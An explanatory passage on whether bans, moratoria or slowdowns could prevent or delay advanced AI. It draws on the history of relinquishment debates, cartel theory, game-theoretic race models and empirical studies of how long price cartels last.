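# Could a Ban or Slowdown Prevent Advanced AI? The Evidence from Theory, Cartels and Past Restraints on Technology

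## The question and the terms it needs

Proposals to ban, pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on people being able to decide not to build a technology, or at least to build it later. Critics usually reply that nobody can make that decision, because a company or country that holds back falls behind one that does not, and the technology arrives anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. Both claims are about how firms, governments and scientists behave when they could build a valuable technology, and there is a long record of that behaviour.

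*Restraint* is any deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology, or to do so more slowly. A *ban* is a prohibition with no set end. A *moratorium*, or pause, is a stop intended to end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as evidence of safety. A *slowdown* is deliberately slower development, which AI companies have called *pacing* since July 2026. These categories overlap in practice, because a moratorium's condition may be impossible to meet and the next government may repeal a ban.

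*Displacement* has two senses, which people in this debate often confuse. In the weaker sense, AI takes over work that humans now do. In the stronger sense, it replaces humanity in deciding what happens. The first need not lead to the second, because machines could do nearly all paid work while people kept control through law and ownership. The difference affects what a restraint would have to cover. Models already on sale can do a good deal of office work, so anyone who wants to protect jobs has to restrict the use of existing systems. Someone who fears a loss of control could restrict only new *frontier models*, the ones at or near the highest capability yet reached.

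### From Butler to the pause letters

The proposal is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than the animals had, with usefulness to humans in place of natural selection. He argued that people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that humans would eventually stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He did not expect the machines to be cruel, since they would need people to feed and repair them, and he thought people might be better off as domestic animals than they had been in the wild. But people would lose their supremacy, which is displacement in the stronger sense.

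His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. He expected the objection that this was impossible, and replied that if it was, "the mischief is already done" and people's servitude had begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but people still raise the same objection and give much the same answer.

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave the idea its modern form in an essay for Wired (2000). Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves. He proposed *relinquishment*, meaning limits on the development of technologies that are too dangerous and on the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The United States had reasoned that it would be safer without such weapons because they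 took enormous effort to create but others could then duplicate them easily. Treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

Joy acknowledged that the weak point is *verification*, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been a fairly easy case because military work was reasonably separable from commercial work, and tests released radioactivity that monitors could measure. The new technologies were entirely commercial, so inspectors would need to see inside companies on an unprecedented scale, and the companies would resist.

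Most of the replies to Joy disputed his remedy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alarm Joy, agreed about the dangers. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody could call off nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it resulted from a general trend towards smaller parts and many groups were pursuing it for different reasons. Abandoning whole fields, he argued, would be "economic suicide" and would push the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible practitioners. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a promise by engineers not to build things that can replicate in a natural environment. By his own account, he and Joy disagreed about how broad a restraint could be.

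The philosopher Max More was harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised both medicine and military strength. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Partial restraint, he wrote, would be worse than none, because it would disarm the responsible and leave everyone else free to continue. This argument depends on developers who ignore a rule being able to build the technology without those who obey it, a premise More does not defend. Whether they can depends on what the technology takes to build.

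Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could pick the right technologies to forgo. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he remarks that people cannot say even with hindsight whether cars have been good on balance. In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected to Joy's forecast itself. They thought that technological prophets have tunnel vision and ignore the society in which people develop and use a technology, which makes the predicted future look unavoidable. Another version of their reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, opens with the 1950s prediction of a small nuclear power plant in every home. This never happened, and no campaign of relinquishment was needed to prevent it. The example is evidence that predicted technologies are not inevitable,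 but it does not show that deliberate restraint works.

For years afterwards, even people who feared advanced AI rarely discussed slowing it down. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* mocks people who thought they might build a machine that could remake the world, yet considered it delusional to try to coordinate with others on not building one. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Calls to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, followed in 2025, and the *Pacing the Frontier* petition came in July 2026. Some critics attribute such petitions to a wish for favourable regulation or publicity. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) rejected that charge on behalf of the fellow signatories he knew.

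### The inevitability claim at its strongest

The saying "you can't stop progress" is too vague to test, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) states a more careful version, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if efforts in science and technology "do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom reasons that neglect does not keep a capability out of reach for long, because researchers come upon it by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

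The conjecture gives less support to the view that restraint is pointless than its name suggests. It does not specify when a capability will be developed or by whom. Bostrom allows that how soon society gets a capability may depend on what it funds, and he adds that having a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think that a thirty-year delay was achievable and very valuable.

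The conjecture is a serious obstacle only to permanent prevention. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban would have to make advanced AI an exception of the second kind.

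The condition about effort offers another way out, but people would have to stop research across a very wide range of fields, because the condition covers science and technology as a whole. Under a ban on AI alone, work in chip-making, mathematics and neuroscience would continue. By Bostrom's reasoning, that work would keep making AI easier to build, so the ban would need stricter enforcement each decade.

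Bostrom offers this as a conjecture, and says that one may find the underlying idea plausible without believing it strictly true. Past cases cannot settle the matter, because a technology that everyone has left alone for a century might still be developed in the next one. They are much better evidence about delay.

### Compute, algorithms and data

How hard AI is to build depends on three inputs. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a system, measured in arithmetic operations. *Algorithms* are the design of the model and the procedure by which it learns. *Data* is what the model learns from, such as text, images, computer code, human ratings of its answers and practice problems with checkable solutions. The inputs can partly substitute for one another. *Algorithmic progress* means better algorithms that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

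Developers use compute at two stages. *Training* builds a model by running very many chips together for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers (the model's weights) that determine what it does. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it takes far fewer chips per copy. A limit on training therefore has to cover only a small number of very large sites, while a limit on inference would have to cover many smaller ones. A halt to training can prevent new models, but existing ones would remain usable because anyone with a copy of the weights and a modest number of chips can keep running them.

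Joy had warned that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining, and that people can copy them freely. Most recent proposals for restraint start from the observation that AI does depend on physical resources that are hard to produce. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, describes this dependence in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, among them ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. These companies rely on extremely expensive and unusual equipment. The chips are fairly specialised, the data centres that hold them use a great deal of power, and frontier training runs are expensive. Governments could therefore count, inspect or withhold some of what AI developers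 need. The essayist Gwern Branwen has even considered targeting chip factories to slow Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip.

This bears on More's missing premise, because hold-outs that cannot get enough chips cannot simply carry on where the others left off. But the leverage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance, analyses which events and changes in AI development would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.

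Algorithmic progress is the main reason for doubt. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If a leading developer stops and a rival with a fraction *f* of its compute continues, the rival needs log₂(1/*f*) halvings to catch up. With a tenth of the compute, that is 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years; with a hundredth, it is 6.6, or roughly four and a half years. The estimate's 95 per cent range is wide, at 5 to 14 months per halving, so a rival with a tenth of the compute could need anywhere from about 17 to 47 months.

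The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps up the pace that the whole field achieved with a great deal of compute for experiments. A small, hidden project would probably be slower, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow in a pause that cut research as well as training, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Algorithmic work is also much harder for an inspector to see than a data centre.

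### One party, several, or all

How much a restraint achieves depends heavily on how many developers it binds. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith uses *capability restraint* to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. This covers a single firm's caution, limits on a developer's money, talent or compute, voluntary agreements that the parties can verify, government enforcement, and social pressure such as boycotts.

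A single developer can act without anyone else's consent. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This gives it only as much time as it was ahead by, which may be very little in a close race. It can also drop out of the race, but the remaining developers would still pose whatever danger it wanted to avoid.

Several developers can hold back together either by agreement or because a law requires it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* points out that a voluntary pause can include only organisations that worry about AI, while a government rule binds a large group whether or not its members worry. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about law within one country. Governments already certify aircraft and medicines without making either, and they could in principle require developers to make a case for safety before each new step in AI.

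Restraint by everyone is the hardest case because no world government exists to impose it. Some countries may never join. Others may *defect*, meaning they break the agreement, secretly or openly, while the rest still keep it. A country would need very intrusive surveillance to be confident that no rival was secretly improving its algorithms, and Carlsmith finds surveillance of that kind frightening in its own right. He guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably sure, for at least a few years, that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world. But he thinks the difficulty of monitoring algorithms is serious, and potentially fatal, for pauses that last decades. He presents these judgements as uncertain.

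A *cartel* is an agreement among competitors to restrict price, output or another dimension of competition. Each member can gain by quietly selling more than its share, and firms outside the cartel benefit without committing to anything. AI developers who agree to hold back appear to face the same temptation. More's Extropy Institute essay had already likened Joy to dominant companies that try to suppress disruptive innovations. How far the comparison holds is disputed, because a developer that believes advanced AI is dangerous may not want to race ahead alone.

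### Three outcomes

An attempt to restrain a technology can have three effects. It can prevent the technology for good, delay it, or change who builds it, as when work that one country forbids moves to another. The last two often happen together. For example, a pause by the most cautious firms might delay a dangerous system by a year but also ensure that a less cautious firm builds it first. Carlsmith has a similar worry that democracies could regulate themselves and lose their lead to authoritarian states.

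A pause can delay advanced AI by more or less time than the pause itself lasts. If chips and methods keep improving while training stands still, they create an *overhang*, unused potential that could cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. A ten-year moratorium could then delay the systems it targeted by much less than ten years. The delay can also outlast the moratorium if researchers leave the field and investors put their money elsewhere. Evidence that a ban eventually collapsed is therefore evidence against permanent prevention, but it doesn't establish how long the ban delayed the technology or who was in the lead when it ended.

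## Theory: when rivals can keep an agreement to hold back

The claim that an AI agreement would collapse like a cartel comes from economics, but economic theory predicts that cartels collapse only under certain conditions. Whether a member cheats depends on how long it can do so unpunished and how much it loses afterwards. Economists can use these two factors to calculate how patient the members must be for the agreement to hold.

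### The cartel condition

Suppose that *n* equal firms agree to keep prices high and share a total profit of π each period. Each firm values future profit less than present profit. Its *discount factor*, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1: a dollar next period is worth *d* dollars now, a dollar the period after that is worth *d*², and so on. If everyone keeps the agreement for ever, each firm's profits are worth

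(π/*n*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (π/*n*) / (1 − *d*).

Now one firm secretly undercuts the others and takes the whole market. The others need *k* periods to detect this, after which cooperation ends for good and competition drives profits to zero. Defecting is therefore worth

π(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᵏ⁻¹) = π(1 − *d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *d*ᵏ, or

*d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

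*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the version with immediate detection (*k* = 1). *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) gives a more general version that includes the delay.

With four firms and detection after one period, *d* must be at least 0.75. If detection takes four periods, the minimum rises to about 0.93, and with eight firms and the same delay it is about 0.97. Adding firms makes cheating more attractive because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more of its rivals' business to take.

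These thresholds are less demanding than they look. If a period is a quarter of a year, four firms that take a year to catch a cheat can sustain an agreement as long as none of them discounts future profit by more than 33 per cent a year. For eight firms the limit is 14 per cent. Many established companies are probably more patient than that, so the theory does not imply that cartels must fail, and some have lasted for years. But they may never form, because, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, firms that could collude may go on competing, which is also stable.

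### Detecting a cheat

Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treated enforcement as a problem of information. A seller can give a large customer a secret discount and deny it, so the other cartel members have to infer cheating from the customers they lose. But customers also leave for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing against someone whose die may be loaded, where hundreds of extra losses would prove cheating but a few would not.

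Stigler calculated how much a cheating firm could gain before its rivals became suspicious. With 10 sellers, 100 customers and a 90 per cent chance that a customer stays with its usual seller, a firm could raise its sales by 5.4 per cent by taking customers from any one rival, or by about 50 per cent by taking them from all nine. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the limit would fall to about 29 per cent. He thought the best safeguard was to fix each member's share of the market and inspect its output, as many legal cartels did. Inspecting accounts gave only limited assurance.

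An agreement on AI could copy this by limiting compute, if inspectors had the technology to check the limits. Research is harder to restrict. Stigler doubted that firms could collude on "directions of research", because they would have no clear joint policy to agree on. A cap on the number of operations in a training run is much more definite than a promise about research, but it does not limit algorithmic progress.

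Bad luck can also look like cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that cannot see each other's prices. Demand sometimes vanishes, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival cheated. If firms always forgave a bad period, each would cheat and blame the market. They therefore have to respond to every bad period with a temporary price war, even when nobody has cheated. If demand vanishes more than half the time, the agreement fails however patient the firms are. AI developers could face the same uncertainty when a rival suddenly produces a much better model, because the rival might have broken a compute limit or found a better algorithm. A pact that ended permanently after the first suspicious result would probably not last long.

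### Outsiders and decisive leads

The risk that outsiders will enter a market weakens a cartel even before they arrive. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if there is a chance ρ in each period that an outsider drives all the members out of business, the members behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)*d* rather than *d*, because they may lose the future profit anyway. For four firms with immediate detection, a 10 per cent chance raises the minimum *d* from 0.75 to 0.83. Above 25 per cent, the agreement cannot hold at all. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers outside an AI agreement could get enough chips to overtake the members. A growing market helps a fixed group of firms to cooperate, because they have more future profit to lose, but it also attracts outsiders.

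So far the defector has always suffered later for its gains, but it might not if its advantage is permanent. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss firms that agree not to build too many factories. A firm that breaks the agreement presents the others with a "fait accompli", and if factories never wear out and demand is constant, such an agreement cannot survive.

Advanced AI could be an extreme case of this. An essay in Lawfare describes a belief among participants in the race between the United States and China that the winner could gain unassailable military dominance, though the essay itself argues that the race is misguided. Let *w* be the chance that a defector gains a lead nobody can overcome, and so keeps the whole profit for ever. The cartel condition becomes

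(1 − *w*)*d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Even perfectly patient parties, with *d* = 1, can then keep the agreement only if *w* is no more than 1/*n*, which makes an AI agreement weaker in this respect than an ordinary cartel. Defection becomes worthwhile once the chance of a decisive lead exceeds one in four with four developers, or one in eight with eight.

The likelihood of such a lead is uncertain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and that AI development may be a race with no finishing line. In that case, rivals would have time to retaliate. But Askell et al. also note that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played only once, where nobody can reward or punish anybody later.

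Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion on research and development is "very unlikely", because the work is hard to monitor and its results are uncertain and slow to appear. This is evidence against an informal understanding among AI companies, but weaker evidence against a treaty with inspectors, because the conclusion concerns firms quietly cooperating for profit. The models also assume that firms have no reason to fear their own product.

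### If the racer also bears the disaster

A party that builds dangerous AI might endanger itself, whereas a firm that cuts its price usually does not. Suppose a party would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and lose 100 in a disaster, and breaking the agreement adds *q* to the chance of disaster. Breaking it is then worth 10 − 100*q*, which is negative if *q* is above 10 percentage points. In that case, a party that expects the others to hold back will hold back too, however impatient it is and even if nobody could punish it. In general, this happens when *q* is greater than the gain divided by the loss.

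Whether a party should race if its rival does is a separate question. Suppose there are two parties, a lone racer takes 10 from the other, and neither gains anything if both race. The table gives one party's expected payoff under two beliefs about the risk.

| Outcome for the party | Low risk: 5% if one races, 8% if both do | High risk: 20% if one races, 25% if both do |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
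| It races alone | +5 | −10 |
| Only its rival races | −15 | −30 |
| Both race | −8 | −25 |

The low-risk column is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each party does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. The high-risk column is an *assurance game*, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each party wants to do what the other does. Mutual restraint is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its choice alone. A race that both would rather avoid is also an equilibrium, because a party whose rival is racing loses 5 by joining, from 5 added points of risk, but loses 10 by staying out.

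The parties in an assurance game still need some trust. With these numbers, a party can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust would be enough without some later reward or punishment.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about a race between states to build superintelligence, which it treats as a trust dilemma because the dangers are so great. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the prisoner's dilemma is central to the case for racing, and argues that racing is not in a party's own interest when the dangers and the likelihood of provoking opponents to race are taken into account. The prisoner's dilemma view is still common. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of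 safe practices as a stag hunt.

### Grace's case against the arms-race picture

Katja Grace made an early version of the argument in the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI. In her ordinary arms race, each of two players loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so building is always the better choice. In her "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so neither player has a reason to build. She then supposes that building brings a 50 per cent chance of doom. A lone builder expects to lose 1, a player left behind loses 10, and each loses 6 if both build, so each should do whatever the other does.

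The result depends heavily on that 50 per cent. If her other numbers stay the same, a lone builder facing a chance *q* of doom expects a payoff of 9 − 20*q*, so building alone is better than holding back until *q* reaches 45 per cent. Below that, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. From 45 to 90 per cent it is an assurance game, and above 90 per cent a player should not build even if the other does. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which would make the game an ordinary arms race in her model.

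She says that she made the numbers up, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss would lower the threshold. The disagreement is therefore about how bad a disaster would be compared with letting a rival win. She says friends often reply that if a rival with worse values will build AI anyway, it is worth racing to be the one in control, even for a very small chance of surviving.

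Grace answers with a model in which safety work also helps the rival. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of a player's own safety work carries over to the rival. The player should put all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. Making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance to win. She warns that such models are flawed and that plausible changes to the numbers change the answer. The rival may also ignore the safety work, which would remove the advantage.

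She also argues that coordination doesn't always require an agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty, because people know it is bad for them. If building dangerous AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information could do much to discourage people from building it.

### Disagreement about the risk

Everybody agrees about sand, but rivals may disagree about the risk of advanced AI, which weakens the comparison. Suppose one party believes the high-risk column of the table and its rival believes the low-risk one. The rival will race whatever the worried party does. Knowing this, the worried party does better to race too, since racing gives it −25 and holding back gives it −30. It ends up in the race it fears, even though it would willingly have kept an agreement. This can happen even if the rival is not an optimist, as long as the worried party thinks it more than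 two-thirds likely that the rival will race.

A larger group of developers is more likely to include one that judges the danger too small to matter. If each of ten developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. Askell and colleagues write that careless companies see little to lose by exploiting the others' caution, so cautious companies expect them to do it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that military planners, intelligence analysts and laboratory scientists judge uncertainty differently even within one government. Evidence of danger that persuaded all the parties could therefore do more for an agreement than a stricter penalty for breaking it.

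Agreement about the risk may not be enough, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms all players equally. Because the harm enters every player's payoff identically, it cancels out of their choice of when to move, and even an enormous catastrophe does not deter them. This objection is strong where someone is going to deploy the technology anyway, but weaker where everyone is still holding back, because a party that starts the race then adds a danger that nobody would otherwise face.

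Rivals can be tempted to develop unsafely even when the danger makes safety better for both. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by always being safe if the risk of disaster is above 13 per cent.

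Companies may also bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. As Askell and colleagues note, a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe if its liability is limited to what it can pay. Its directors might care about the remaining harm, and they would certainly care about their own deaths. But a disaster that mostly harmed other people could leave companies in a prisoner's dilemma even if humanity would lose heavily from the race.

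### What happens to safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who have no agreement. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

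If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

More information makes this worse. When every team can see all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but a close rival forces it to cut safety. The chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The difference is larger when μ is 2, which makes skill count for more and cutting corners for less. Two uninformed teams then take no risk, while two informed teams run a 42 per cent risk. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

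The effect is more mixed in a later model of races between states, presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). States that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close compete harder.

This complicates Stigler's point about detection. Members of an agreement need to know what their rivals are doing, but in these theoretical models the danger comes from knowing how capable those rivals are. Inspectors of AI projects would probably learn something about both. If the agreement then broke down, the parties might start racing with a clearer idea of how close they were to each other.

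The percentages in Armstrong and colleagues' model depend on the values they chose and are not forecasts. Their suggested refinements include different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time. In an online discussion of the model, *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that developers need some safety for their product to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. The model has a bigger gap when applied to a ban or pause, because no team in it can decide not to build. It covers how carefully the winner works, so it cannot show whether rivals could delay the technology.

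### Making cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues studied cooperation over safety, which is an easier goal than a halt. They count companies as cooperating if all of them invest enough in developing AI responsibly, even if they still compete in other ways. Companies are more willing to do this when they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates and lose a lot if everyone defects. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting another's caution.

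In the table's high-risk column, a party loses 30 if it is left behind and 25 if it joins the race. If a treaty offered it compensation worth more than 5 for being left behind, it would hold back whatever its rival did. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a similar bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. They find that this bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

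Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies a good deal. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest in safety to different degrees. A company may also defect unintentionally by failing to foresee a danger, and if an agreement is unclear, the others may be unsure whether anyone has broken it.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" considers why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market is valuable to them too. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The paper also compares two self-regulation schemes, and notes that the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because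 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions. A government could similarly enforce a safety rule on the AI developers within its borders, whereas a secret price cartel has no outside authority to punish members who cheat.

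## The record of cartels: how long they last and whether they slow innovation

Even without an outside authority to punish cheats, many price cartels have lasted for years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared studies of cartels from the early nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years depending on the sample, and about five years was typical. But many cartels broke up within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer would not cooperate in raising prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown.

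The average cartel lasts five years, which is at least as long as many ordinary businesses last. Levenstein and Suslow cite figures showing that 61.5 per cent of new entrants to American industries between 1963 and 1982 had left within five years. A restraint on frontier AI that lasted as long as the average cartel would delay development substantially but not prevent it permanently.

A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 5.8.

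### The cartels nobody caught

Nobody has a random sample of cartels. Most modern samples contain only cartels that prosecutors caught, and prosecutors have more time to catch those that last longer. If the chance of detection were 10 per cent a year, they would catch 10 per cent of the cartels that would otherwise last one year, but 65 per cent of those that would otherwise last ten. The sample would then make cartels look more durable than they are. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that their averages may be too high for this reason.

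There are also errors in the other direction. Prosecution ended almost 80 per cent of the 81 cartels, and some of them might otherwise have continued for decades. The best-hidden cartels never enter the data. Samples of legal cartels don't depend on prosecutors, but they often record only how long a written agreement ran, and some agreements continued on paper with little effect on prices.

The longest average duration, 10 years, comes from a sample of legal Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported. Government backing might similarly help an AI agreement last. But the 2006 review leaves out state-run cartels, such as the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, because their aims and means of enforcement differ from those of private firms. An AI treaty would probably have more in common with state-run cartels than with most of the cartels in the averages.

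### What ends a cartel

Stigler thought secret cheating was the main threat to a cartel. The older international samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed give him some support.

| International cartels in the sample | Average life (years) | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by entry or substitutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 cartels, 1819–1964 | 3.8 | 44% | 26% |
| 29 cartels, 1819–1964 | 4.6 | 59% | 41% |
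| 54 cartels, 1888–1984 | 7.3 | 33% | 33% |
| 71 cartels, 1920–1939 | 3.7 | 24% | 16% |

The average in the last row covers only the 28 cartels that ended before the Second World War. Wars, government action and other outside events caused most of the remaining break-ups.

The third column combines secret cheating by members with their failure to agree on new terms when conditions change. Case studies can separate the two because they can often draw on the cartel's own papers. In 50 episodes of collusion across 19 industries, cheating ended fewer than a tenth, bargaining problems about a quarter, and entry by outsiders just over a third. Researchers did not choose these industries at random, and successful cartels leave better records, so the figures may understate how often cheating destroys a cartel in its first months. They still suggest that outsiders and failed renegotiation threaten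 an established agreement more than secret cheating does.

Producers outside a cartel can quickly undermine it. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and by 1994 the members of the vitamin B6 cartel had recognised that it was no longer viable. American salt producers tried repeatedly to collude in the nineteenth century, sometimes with help from state governments, but no arrangement lasted more than a year or two because it was too easy for others to start making salt.

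Levenstein and Suslow also conclude that unexpected shocks and very rapid growth undermine cartels, whereas regular business cycles do little harm because members can plan for them. An AI agreement would be vulnerable because the cost of a given capability and the ranking of the leading companies can change within months, so members would have to renegotiate often.

The evidence is mixed on whether patience, which the discount factor measures in the cartel condition, helps cartels last. Market interest rates had no apparent effect on the 81 international cartels, but members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow found that, among more than 500 cartels the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. An AI company that urgently needed new investment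 might be similarly impatient, whatever its managers thought about the long run.

Prosecution is only partly a separate cause of cartels ending, because the authorities offer immunity or lower fines to members who confess. As Levenstein and Suslow point out, a company that confesses has decided that the cartel is no longer worth keeping, and the authorities then carry out its defection. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company already in trouble over vitamins, reported a cartel in methionine but kept quiet about another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel had stopped having much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join, whereas the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

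### What the lasting cartels did

Members of lasting cartels worked hard to make cheating visible or impossible. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so that no member set its own prices. Others sent their sales figures to a trade association or an independent company, which collated them. In the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995, senior executives settled the broad terms and lower-level employees shared monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a member that had sold less.

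About a third of the 81 international cartels had some scheme of this kind to compensate members whose sales fell short, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though this doesn't prove that retaliation is harmful, because a cartel already in difficulty has more occasion to retaliate. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that the threat of punishment, the main deterrent to cheating in the theory, holds real agreements together. For AI, this evidence favours inspection and side payments over a pact that relies on everyone racing again after a violation.

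Some cartels also improved with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a national cartel in 1894, and their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. American sugar refiners met weekly to adjust their agreement, partly because members kept finding new ways to cheat. AI developers might likewise learn from a failed first agreement, provided the failure did not give one of them a decisive lead.

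### Whether price cartels slow innovation

Whether rivals can keep an agreement is a separate question from whether it slows down their technology. Economists have disagreed about the second question for decades. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms sheltered from fierce competition have more money for research and a better chance of profiting from it. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate, because it already earns high profits from what it sells.

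*Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025) covers all 461 known cartel cases outside finance in the United States from 1975 to 2016. The cases involved 1,818 firms, of which 833 had filed at least one patent. The paper compares colluding firms with firms in neighbouring industries over the four years before and after each cartel formed. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the comparison firms from the change among the colluding firms so that trends affecting both groups cancel out.

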